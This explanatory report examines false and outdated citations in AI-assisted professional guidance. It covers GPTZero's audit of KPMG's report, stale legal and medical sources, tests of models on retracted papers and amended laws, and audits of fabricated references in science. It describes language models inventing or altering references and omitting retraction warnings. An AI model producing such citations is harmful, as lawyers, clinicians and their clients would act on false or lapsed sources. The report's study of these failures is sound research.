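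GPTZero, which sells citation-checking software, tried to find the source behind each endnote and published its verdicts entry by entry in June 2026. It judged that five endnotes accurately point to real sources, 28 lead to real sources but have altered parts, and 12 are too vague to trace. Even the five are not clean, because GPTZero noted a wrong year or author in three of them. It then judged whether the 33 sources it had found supported KPMG's text. Cross-tabulating its verdicts gives:

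| Endnote | Supports the text | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Only one of the 45 endnotes is accurate and fully supports the text, but GPTZero did not show that any of them cites a nonexistent work. The 12 vague entries include "Slovak Lines. 'Travel and Transportation Services — Slovak Lines.' 2025", which could well be the heading of a company web page. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that in some cases no original existed, which goes further than GPTZero's verdict of "unable to determine".

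GPTZero was also strict in some of its judgments about whether a source supports KPMG's claim. It rejected the source for Sun Life Philippines, an insurer, because the page does not mention agentic AI. But KPMG did not mention agents in that case study either, and wrote only that the insurer had adopted a platform that automates underwriting. The count of 14 unsupportive sources is therefore a little high, though several of the other citations in that count are hard to defend.

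The clearest case involves the Japanese railway company JR East. KPMG wrote that the company's travel platform uses AI agents to recommend ways to travel, predict disruptions and suggest things to do. The endnote reads "JR East. AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications. MaaS Alliance, 2019." Mobility as a service (MaaS) means planning, booking and paying for different kinds of transport through one app. The closest match GPTZero found is a press release headed "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance". JR East's own announcement of 7 November, *MaaS Alliance への加盟について* (2019), explains that the company was joining the Brussels-based alliance to meet foreign partners, study business models and publicise Japanese work. UIC's *Japan* (2019), the international railway association's reprint of the English release, describes a platform that JR East hoped to develop for finding information, buying services and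 paying fares.

GPTZero points out that the release does not mention AI and came out years before anyone sold agentic AI. The release therefore cannot support the claim, but JR East may still have had AI agents in 2025. Ruling that out would take evidence from the company.

KPMG's case study of the Austrian electricity company Verbund appears to credit the company with technology belonging to a startup it was backing. The case study describes Verbund as using AI agents to shift power between solar, hydro and stored sources, and as connecting households, appliances and electric cars. Its source is an announcement that Verbund's venture capital arm was leading an investment in Qurrent, a Swedish startup with an AI platform for controlling renewable energy assets and trading their output. The case study also extends the technology to household appliances, which according to GPTZero the announcement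 does not mention.

KPMG wrote that KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, uses agents to resolve faults autonomously. GPTZero found that the "agents" in the cited Microsoft customer story are human employees. A search for companies with "AI" and "agents" would return such a page, but a person who read it would be unlikely to make the mistake.

The UBS entry gives the exact title of a real article in *Fintech Magazine*, so it would pass any software check that the source exists. But GPTZero found that the article does not describe AI agents, and a UBS spokesperson told the Financial Times that KPMG's account was "factually incorrect", according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. Swiss Federal Railways called its own case study "not accurate" and Transport for London called its one "misleading". NHS Greater Manchester told the newspaper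 that KPMG's text "doesn't really align" with the press release that seemed to be its source. These replies come from the organisations that KPMG described and do not depend on GPTZero's software.

KPMG took the report down while reviewing how it was produced. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, treats it as settled that KPMG used AI to help write the report. The evidence is strong but circumstantial. GPTZero's detector rated several case studies as probably machine-written, and GPTZero suspects that someone asked a research tool for examples of agentic AI in each country and copied the results without checking them.

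The endnotes may also have more than one author. Only numbers 32 to 40 have titles in quotation marks, and they include four of the five endnotes that GPTZero accepted as accurate. GPTZero suggests that a better tool or a human editor explains the difference. These nine endnotes are exactly those for Slovakia, Switzerland and Türkiye, so the material for those three countries may instead have come from different people.

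### Whether an altered citation is a hallucination

"Hallucination" is the usual word for false output from a language model. GPTZero uses both this word and its own term "vibe citing" for altered references as well as invented ones. It illustrates the difference between human error and hallucination with "Deep learning", a 2015 article in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It considers the title "Deep leaning" an ordinary human slip, but calls it a hallucination to give the author as "Samuel LeCun Jackson" and the journal as "Science & Nature".

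GPTZero expects defenders of the KPMG report to call its errors formatting issues, and that view has some merit. Consultancies abbreviate their endnotes, and a busy author may write a short description instead of the title. "Walmart. AI Analytics with Scintilla" is a fair label for a page called "Introducing Scintilla". In GPTZero's table, 11 of the 28 altered entries cite sources that support the text.

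People also garbled titles before chatbots existed. Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 conference paper that cites a work by Kenny and Keane as "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", although the real title is more than twice as long and worded differently.

GPTZero replies that the pattern is too regular for human carelessness. It judged 40 of the 45 titles to be false, and the endnotes repeatedly name the company in the case study as the author of an article that someone else wrote. Bienz and colleagues provide some independent support. They found no rephrased titles in the 2021 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences, but found some in the 2025 proceedings of all four. Such errors were evidently rare before language models, at least in that field, so 28 in one document are hard to explain unless a language model was used.

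Individual entries are much less certain. GPTZero labelled only 16 of the 28 entries hallucinations and the other 12 "unsure", and it did not apply these labels consistently. It found both the title and the author wrong in the entries for Philips and for NHS Greater Manchester, but labelled the Philips entry a hallucination and the NHS entry "unsure".

Both labels concern the cause of an error, which readers usually cannot find out, but they can check whether the change misrepresents the source. In at least five of KPMG's altered entries (Enel X, JR East, UNIQLO, Sun Life and Walmart), the endnote's title mentions AI and the title of the matching page does not. GPTZero judged that four of those five pages fail to support the text, although its verdict on Sun Life is doubtful. "Formatting issue" is a poor description of these title changes, whoever made them, because a reader who trusts a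 title like "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications" will assume the source covers AI and has no reason to check.

The formatting defence also suggests the wrong remedy. If KPMG had corrected every altered title, author and date, the JR East, Verbund and KPN entries would have passed checks of their existence and details, but the claims in the text would still have been false.

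## Stale citations

A citation is stale when the work it cites is no longer valid, even if the work is real, its details are correct and it supports the writer's claim. Stale sources include overruled cases, retracted papers, replaced guidelines, withdrawn standards and old figures that a writer gives as current.

The US Supreme Court set an "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and overruled that decision in *Dobbs* (2022). According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a memo that still applies the test to federal constitutional challenges describes a real standard that is no longer in force. Checking that *Casey* exists would not reveal the error.

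An update to a medical guideline may be a single added sentence. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of an American thyroid cancer guideline. The 2024 version didn't explicitly say how to first treat patients whose cancer had invaded nearby organs or was growing fast. The 2025 version added that radiotherapy or drug treatment may be the best first step. A doctor relying on the older version might wait for a radioiodine scan before choosing a treatment.

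Figures also go out of date. German law used to cap an auditor's liability for negligence at €1 million per audit, but the cap is now €1.5 million for companies outside the capital markets (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026, *Asking For An Old Friend*). A guidance note that gives the old cap would match the old statute.

Retraction does not always mean that a claim is wrong. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* that journals retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations as well as for fraud and mistakes. A plagiarised finding may still be true, although writers should cite the original.

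A reader cannot tell from an old document alone that it has lapsed, because the event that ended its authority came later and happened elsewhere. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search systems, argues that formal events such as enactment and repeal determine whether a law is in force, regardless of how often people repeat its text. Someone checking a citation therefore has to look for later events as well as read the source.

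### Why models cite outdated sources

A model without search access cannot know about changes made after its training data ends. Older guidance has also had more time to accumulate in that data. Suppose a guideline was in force for twelve years, its replacement has been out for one, and 100 new web pages a year repeat whichever version is current. The training data then has 1,200 pages with the old advice and 100 with the new, so 92% of the pages are out of date.

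*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' accuracy on current guidelines declined gradually from older to newer ones, without a sharp drop at the training cutoff. This pattern fits the account above. The researchers suggest that newer guidance appears less often in pretraining corpora, but they did not test this explanation.

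Retrieval can supply newer documents, but search systems usually rank passages by how well they match the query, so a retracted paper still matches a query about its subject. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, distinguishes this from ranking by the state of the evidence. Favouring recent documents does not solve the problem, since the newest document may be a blog post about a law that has not yet taken effect. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which language models used to rank search results placed passages with later dates higher, even though the text was the same.

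The designers of a search tool for American public defenders decided against searching all case law because the results could include overturned cases. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that appeal courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and describes detecting overturned cases automatically as an unsolved problem.

### Tests on retracted papers

Thelwall and colleagues chose 217 papers that had received heavy media and online attention and had been retracted or corrected, or had raised serious concerns. They gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the research quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received average scores between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". For all but eight papers, the first serious criticism appeared before the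 model's training data ended.

The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and the model called the claim false in 1.1% of them. Some of the claims may be true despite the retraction, but the model also endorsed the false claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. That claim rests on a forged fossil, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

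In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three downloadable models directly whether papers had been retracted, because a request to rate a paper does not prompt a model to consider this. The models had no search access. The test included 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them, Google's Gemma 3 identified 16% and DeepSeek R1 identified 12%. All three missed 125 of the papers. They wrongly called a sound paper retracted in about 0.1% of usable answers, so they had learned something about retractions, but their explanations were usually wrong.

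Commercial chatbots did better in a test on stem cell research. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted papers into questions ("Which study concludes that...?") and put them to three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted papers in 74 answers and disclosed the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both counts). Grok 3 drew on retracted papers in 69 answers and disclosed the retraction in 32. DeepSeek relied on a retracted paper only once, but it fabricated references in 82 answers. Finding the retracted papers was not a mistake, since the questions practically asked for them, but more than a third of ChatGPT's answers based on them, and more than half of Grok's, gave no warning.

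Writers of guidance more often ask for an overview of a topic. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer et al., 2026) tested nine free tools with such requests, using the keywords of 15 retracted papers. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace, a tool sold for research, did so in 8. The researchers also asked each tool to summarise the paper, say whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 answered everything correctly for 8 papers. SciSpace and two other research tools, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none, perhaps because their databases do not update regularly. The ranking of the tools is uncertain because the test used only 15 papers. However, Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports a similar failure among 21 chatbots,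 which also gave different answers to the same prompt.

### Tests on superseded guidelines

Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of guidelines that the same organisation had issued on the same topic. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and one of the wrong answers 3%. Most of the wrong recommendations it chose were therefore outdated ones, even though the questions gave the year of the current guideline.

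One search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 percentage points, and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the system found the right guideline but answered incorrectly, which the researchers attribute to conflicting pages in the search results.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations. The models were given each old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, so they did not have to search for it. Answers from the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change 98% of the time and were clinically correct 92% of the time, but included everything that had changed only 78% of the time.

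Answers can be incomplete without being outdated. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, fully applied the new guidance in 58.5% of its answers and kept outdated content in only 5.9%. Other answers left out a condition or misstated how strong the recommendation was. Two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones to be clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but did not measurably increase the share of complete answers.

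### Tests on amended laws and overruled cases

Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions whose answers depend on amendments to German statutes after 1 November 2024. In one, a tenant objects by email to an eviction in February 2025. The email is valid, but until the end of 2024 the law required a signed letter. The researchers chose two models whose training data ended before the amendments, and tested them alone, with web search, and with a system that reads the date in the question and retrieves only provisions in force on that day. The table shows the share of answers that received full marks from another language model, whose scores agreed well with a legal expert's.

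| Source of the law | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Provisions filtered by date | 83% | 46–50% | 83–87% | 50–51% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a 40% success rate is no better than guessing. Working alone, ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, while Claude declined 22 times. Newer models have been trained on these amendments, but they will have the same trouble with laws that change after their training ends.

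The evidence on overruled cases is less direct. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether models given the full text of US Supreme Court opinions could identify the earlier decisions those opinions explicitly overruled. Across 236 pairs of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 scored 82% on opinions since 1954 but 35% on those before 1882. The test measures how well a model reads an opinion, not how often it would cite an overruled case in a memo. It does suggest that a model can miss what a court has overruled even when it has the overruling opinion.

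### When an old source is the right one

Whether a citation is stale depends on what the writer uses it for. A history of abortion law has to cite *Casey*, and some current disputes also require old sources. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) explains that a court hearing a medical negligence case needs the medical knowledge of the time when the doctor acted. If a German auditor negligently approved false accounts in March 2020 and the company lost €1.2 million, the old liability cap still applies, and the company can recover only €1 million.

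Models do much worse on cases governed by a law that has since been replaced. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law still governed half of these cases. Nine models had to select the relevant provisions and the right version of each. The score was the number of correct selections divided by the number of provisions that either the court or the model selected. Every model scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the older law did.

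The models mainly erred by applying the new code to old events, although they could usually tell which statute a provision came from. Adding a hint about temporal law to the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5. A rule that rejected old sources would make models more likely to apply new law to old events.

These results seem to conflict with the German ones, where models applied old law to new events, but in both cases the models may have defaulted to the version most familiar from training. The German amendments came after the training data ended, whereas the Chinese code had been in force for years.

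A guideline can also be out of date in one country and current in another. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity has revised its 2018 guideline, but the revision does not bind a health service elsewhere that adopted and kept the 2018 text. If an international report cited the 2018 version, the citation would be stale only for Korean readers. Even within one country, a reference may be ambiguous if it doesn't name the issuer. Bui and Tran Minh (2026), in *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, found 72 decisions numbered 01/2024/QĐ-UBND, issued by different Vietnamese local authorities. Repealing one would not affect the others.

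### Documents that age after publication

Some documents are correct when they come out and become wrong later. Bui and Tran Minh traced the citations in 78,361 answers to legal questions, published on Vietnam's largest legal portal. They found that 36% of the answers now cite at least one law no longer in force. Most of these were correct at first: 23,803 answers cite a law that was in force at publication and has since been replaced. But 8,116 answers, about 10% of the total, cite a law that had already lapsed. (Some answers fall into both groups, and the dates come from the portal's own records, not the official gazette.)

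One answer from 1 January 2025 explains how much leave a husband gets when his wife has a caesarean. It quotes the 2014 social insurance law word for word, but a new law replaced that one six months after the answer was published. The author made no mistake, but a model trained on the page in 2027 could learn a rule that no longer applies.

An outdated citation can also look unsupported. Article 111 of Vietnam's 2012 Labour Code covered annual leave. In the 2019 code, Article 111 covers weekly breaks and annual leave is in Article 113. A reader who looks up the old reference in the current code finds an article on a different subject.

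A fair comparison of stale citations in machine-written guidance and the writing it replaces would count only those that were already stale at publication, because sound citations age at the same rate whoever wrote them. When a citation became stale matters much less for training data, because a model may learn an outdated rule from a page that was wrong at publication or one that became outdated later.

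### Stale citations by human authors

People cited retracted papers long before chatbots existed. Thelwall and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that new citations to a paper decline after its retraction but do not stop, and that most of these later citations are positive. Policy documents, which are much closer to professional guidance than journal articles, also continue to cite retracted work. Fabricated references seem to have been rare before language models, so a rise in them is much easier to attribute to those models than a rise in citations of retracted papers.

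The earlier research does not settle whether models do worse than people. It counts citations in published documents, whereas the tests on models use prepared questions about papers already known to be retracted. The Vietnamese figure, that 10% of answers cited law that had already lapsed when they were published, is closer to a baseline for professional guidance. But those answers date from before chatbots to 2026, and models may have written some of the later ones. A direct test would count the already lapsed sources in guidance that people and models wrote on the same topics at the same time.

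The result would probably depend on how each author worked. A journal's website will usually show a notice on a retracted paper, but a saved copy may not. A model that answers from its parameters is not shown a notice, while one that searches only legal provisions in force on the relevant date avoids much of the problem, as the German results show.

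## How often false references reach publication

The argument's second premise is that machine-written guidance contains false or stale citations more often than the writing it replaces. No one seems to have counted such citations in a representative sample of guidance documents. Researchers have instead counted false references in scientific papers, where software can check cited titles against databases of published work. Their audits cover fabricated references and some altered ones, but not unsupported or stale ones.

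### Counting the excess over a baseline

For their May 2026 audit, Zhao and colleagues drew their 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post online without journal peer review. arXiv covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv biology, and SSRN the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical papers, and the researchers used a 10% random sample of them.

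The researchers looked up each cited title in an index built from two academic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others cited non-academic sources or had titles that the software had misread. The researchers used a language model to remove the non-academic references and clean up the titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the references that were still unmatched.

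About 1.7 million references (1.54% of 111 million) went unmatched, and chatbots cannot have invented most of them. The software also failed to match some references in papers from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers checked unmatched references by hand and found formatting faults and real works missing from the main databases. The unmatched share stayed fairly level until late 2022, so they treated that level as the method's ordinary error rate and counted only the excess as invented. For example, if the software could not match 1.0% of references in 2021 papers and 1.4% in 2025 papers, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4%, though this would not show which references were invented.

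| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends held until December, the four collections gained 146,932 such references in 2025.

The method assumes that the ordinary error rate would have stayed level without language models. That assumption could fail if, for example, authors began citing more works too new for the databases, though the Google Scholar search should have found many of those. However, the method undercounts false references in two ways. It counts a reference as real if several papers cite a work with the same title, so an invented work that several authors have copied can pass. It also ignores wrong authors and dates when the title is right.

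The timing and distribution of the excess suggest that language models caused it. It appeared in 2023, grew fastest from mid-2024, and was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44). Individual papers with more of these signs also had more unmatched references. The estimates average over all papers, including those written without a model, so the rate in machine-assisted papers must be higher. If models had supplied the references in a fifth of arXiv papers, for instance, the rate in those papers would be about 2%.

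Zhao and colleagues also measured how many nonexistent references screening removes. arXiv's moderators reject some submissions but do not audit reference lists. By August 2025, the 30,981 rejected manuscripts in the study contained nonexistent references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still passed moderation. The researchers then compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of those references remained. This figure may overstate how many fabrications editors missed, because some of the unmatched references were presumably real works that nobody had a reason to remove. Rates varied little with journal impact, except that they were markedly lower in the top tenth of journals and higher in the bottom tenth.

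### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues counted individual references, in a letter that *The Lancet* also published in May 2026. They searched nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with an identifier, such as a PubMed number, software retrieved the matching record and compared it with the details in the paper. If they disagreed and filters found no harmless explanation, such as an abbreviated title, the software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed the reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work.

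The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in January and early February 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two, but a 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 among its 30 checked references. Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers, which matters for professional guidance because guideline writers rely on reviews to summarise the evidence.

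The software's precision, meaning the share of flagged references that really were fabricated, was 91%. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the researchers did not estimate recall, meaning the share of all fabricated references that the software flagged. The true number depends on both:

true number = number flagged × precision / recall

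The software flagged 4,046 references with 91% precision, so about 3,680 of them were fabricated. If it caught half of all the fabricated references, the true number is about 7,400, and if it caught a tenth, about 36,800.

The audit probably missed a large share of fabricated references, because its software could check only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had an identifier, and a work that does not exist normally has none. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that the most blatant fakes are likely to be among the 23% left out. The commenter also suspected that many of the fakes the audit did catch had identifiers only because publishers' software had attached those of other papers. The commenter measured neither effect, but the first follows from the audit's design.

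Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods, although the team had validated the software on 500 records. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that the letter did not separate references essential to a paper's conclusions from incidental ones.

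The Lancet letter does not show that language models wrote the references. It also mentions paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, and deliberate misconduct. It does not cover ordinary mistakes, which are far more common. Topaz and colleagues cite systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. Neither their audit nor the one by Zhao and colleagues shows whether language models have changed that rate.

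### Audits that check by hand

Conferences publish fewer papers, so researchers can check every suspicious reference by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) held in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged at least one reference as suspicious in 2,950 papers, but hand checks confirmed false references in only 295 of them. Among papers with a single flagged reference, about 5% had a false one.

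Confirmed cases rose from 20 papers (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%. Sakai and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, partly because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The problem continued in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organisers of ACL found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

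Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found a similar rise on a smaller scale in research on teaching computing. They confirmed three fabricated references at the field's main symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers had at least one. Their audit also shows why references need to be checked by hand. Of the 828 references they examined because the authors' names looked wrong, 229 were correct in the printed paper, and the mistakes were in the publisher's database.

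### How 17% became 0.14%

The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, from January 2026, made this kind of mistake on a large scale when it reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers were untraceable. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of failures, the author, Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey, rechecked the data and withdrew the result in November.

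When the software dropped a space while reading a PDF, a DOI (an article's permanent identifier) could run into the text after it and stop working. The software also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. None of the 939 citations that it had counted as phantoms was fabricated. İlter's new check automatically confirmed 652 of them as real works, and 208 matched no reference in the papers. The software had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 false references that İlter eventually found.

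For the second version, İlter took the references from the papers' LaTeX files, searched for each one in several databases, and reviewed 326 doubtful cases individually. The 13 false references were 0.14% of the 9,012 that could be checked, with a 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.25%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats references as independent and 11 of the 13 came from two papers.

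Nine of the 13 fabricated references share a real work's subject but have invented authors and an altered title or venue. For example, one cites "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases", which resembles a real article with a different title in a different journal. Two of the nine include the real work's correct identifier, so software that tests only whether an identifier works would accept them. Because İlter could name the real work behind each of the nine, another auditor might call them altered and count only the other four as fabricated, which would make the rate 0.04%.

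### Why the totals differ

The audits differ in what they count and in how much of it they can see:

| Audit | What it counts as false | Share of references | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2025 | Excess of titles that no database matches | 0.21–1.91%, by collection | No single figure |
| Topaz and colleagues, late 2025 | Works with an identifier that no database lists | About 0.013% | 0.22% (all of 2025) |
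| Sakai and colleagues, 2025 | Works that hand checks cannot find, or with at least two false details | Not counted | 2.59% |
| Denny and colleagues, 2026 | Works that hand checks cannot find, with provably false details | Not given | 2.3% |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 2025–26 | Works that hand checks cannot find, or that mix real and invented details | 0.14% | 8% (4 of 50) |

Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Papers in their audit had an average of 39 references that the software could check, so the rate works out to about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for PubMed Central a few months earlier, about 20 times as high.

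Much of this gap probably comes from the identifier requirement, which removes the references most likely to be false. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues also includes references to real works whose titles are too altered for the software to match. The true share of fabricated references in biomedical papers probably lies between the two figures. The totals are even further apart because 146,932 is an estimate for a single year across four collections, while 4,046 is a count of flagged cases over about three years in one collection.

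The share of affected papers also depends on how many references each paper has. İlter's survey papers had 186 references on average and the conference papers about 42, so a survey has more chances to include a false one.

The studies also seem to differ on how false references are distributed. Zhao and colleagues describe a thin spread across many papers and reject the idea that a few careless authors are responsible, while İlter found most of the cases in two papers. These results are compatible, because the worst of İlter's papers had seven false references out of 336 (2%) and would count in the larger audit as one of the many papers with a small share.

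### Whether grey literature must be worse

Zhao and colleagues think false references are likely to be more common, harder to detect and less often corrected in government reports, legal filings, clinical documents and corporate knowledge bases than in science. They regard science as the best case because it has large indexes, strong habits of citation and several layers of review. The other documents lack comparable systems for verification.

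There is good evidence that they are harder to detect. Of the 326 doubtful references that İlter reviewed, 79 were real grey literature, such as technical reports and blog posts, and only 13 were fabricated. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of the references its own software could not find had legitimate explanations, one of which was that they were grey literature. An audit of consultancy reports would have this problem with most of the references it checked. It would also usually have to use PDF files, as İlter's first version did, because firms do not publish their source files.

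Scientific publishers rarely correct false references, so it is unclear whether organisations correct their grey literature even less often. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that the Lancet audit identified, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. By contrast, KPMG took its customer service report down after journalists asked about it. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy, and that the European cybersecurity agency ENISA reissued a report with some of its links corrected. All three acted after outsiders found the errors, so these cases are not evidence about documents that nobody examined.

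The best support for the claim that false references are more common in grey literature comes from SSRN. Its working papers are grey literature, and its rate of 1.91% is about five times arXiv's and nine times bioRxiv's. Many of its papers are also on law and public policy, so they are closer to professional guidance than papers in biology or physics are.

The absence of peer review probably does not explain this gap, because bioRxiv has no journal review either, yet its rate is slightly lower than that of the peer-reviewed papers in PubMed Central. SSRN also differs in who writes for it. Among SSRN papers with false references, 51% had a last author with no publications before 2023, compared with 3.7% in PubMed Central. Subject may matter too, but Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate for social science from SSRN papers, so their data cannot separate the effect of the field from that of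 the collection. The SSRN estimate is also based on less data. Dividing the number of false references by the rate suggests a sample of about 40,000 references for August 2025, compared with about 860,000 for arXiv.

A simple formula shows how much the lack of review could matter:

published rate = g × e × (1 − c)

Here g is the share of references that authors take from a model, e is the share of those that are false, and c is the share of false ones removed before publication. Review mainly affects c, so if it catches few false references, its absence can explain little of the difference between collections. If moderation lets 78.8% of false references through and journals then let 85.3% of those through, the two together remove about a third. A document that skips both would have about 1.5 times as many false references, far less than the gap between SSRN and bioRxiv. This is a rough guide,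 because the two percentages come from different collections and authors who expect review may be more careful before they submit.

Any larger difference would have to come from g and e, and it could go either way. Guidance often needs recent and specialised sources, which models get wrong more often in controlled tests. But Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates among authors working alone or in small teams, and large firms often assign several people to a report. A partner's signature may also prompt more checking than a preprint receives, although the KPMG and PwC reports show that it does not always.

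The 1.91% figure also covers only references to academic work, because Zhao and colleagues removed the others before counting. Guidance relies heavily on the kinds of sources they removed, such as company reports, web pages and government statistics. GPTZero examined an EY Canada report on loyalty schemes and found that more than half of the titles in its source list matched nothing real. Those titles were presented as market research and technology journalism. The scientific audits would have excluded most entries of this kind.

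Error rates in other grey literature look higher than those in science. CISAC reports that one count found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in the ENISA report, or about 5%, and that journalists found fault with at least six of 67 academic citations in the South African draft, or about 9%. But people examined these documents closely because they already suspected errors, so these percentages can't be taken as the rate for grey literature in general. Similarly, 60% of the checked references in the Lancet audit's worst paper were false, but that isn't the rate for biomedical papers.

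A fair comparison would require people to check every reference in random samples of guidance documents from before 2022 and from today. Overton, an index of millions of policy documents, could supply part of the sample. The sample would have to be large because false references cluster in a few documents. If one guidance note in 100 had a false reference, a random sample of 300 would contain about three such notes, with a 5% chance of containing none. The checkers would need to treat older and newer documents the same way, since dead links and abbreviated endnotes make some real sources untraceable whether a person or an AI wrote the document.

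## Reliance on such documents in law, medicine, accountancy and government

A false reference harms a client or patient only if somebody acts on the document that contains it. The argument's third premise is that professionals and other writers rely on machine-written guidance without checking it. For professionals, this could mean three things. They might use a model to draft, as when a lawyer asks a chatbot for cases and pastes them into a brief. They might rely on another body's document, as when a hospital manager repeats a figure from a consultancy's machine-written report. Or they might base a decision on such a document, as when a health minister changes hiring policy because of that figure.

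Most of the public evidence is about professionals using AI to draft documents. It shows that some of them don't check what a model gives them, and they may be no more careful with a published report. Readers also have more reason to trust a report than a chatbot's answer, because the report has the name of a government department or a large firm on its cover.

### Deloitte's welfare review in Australia

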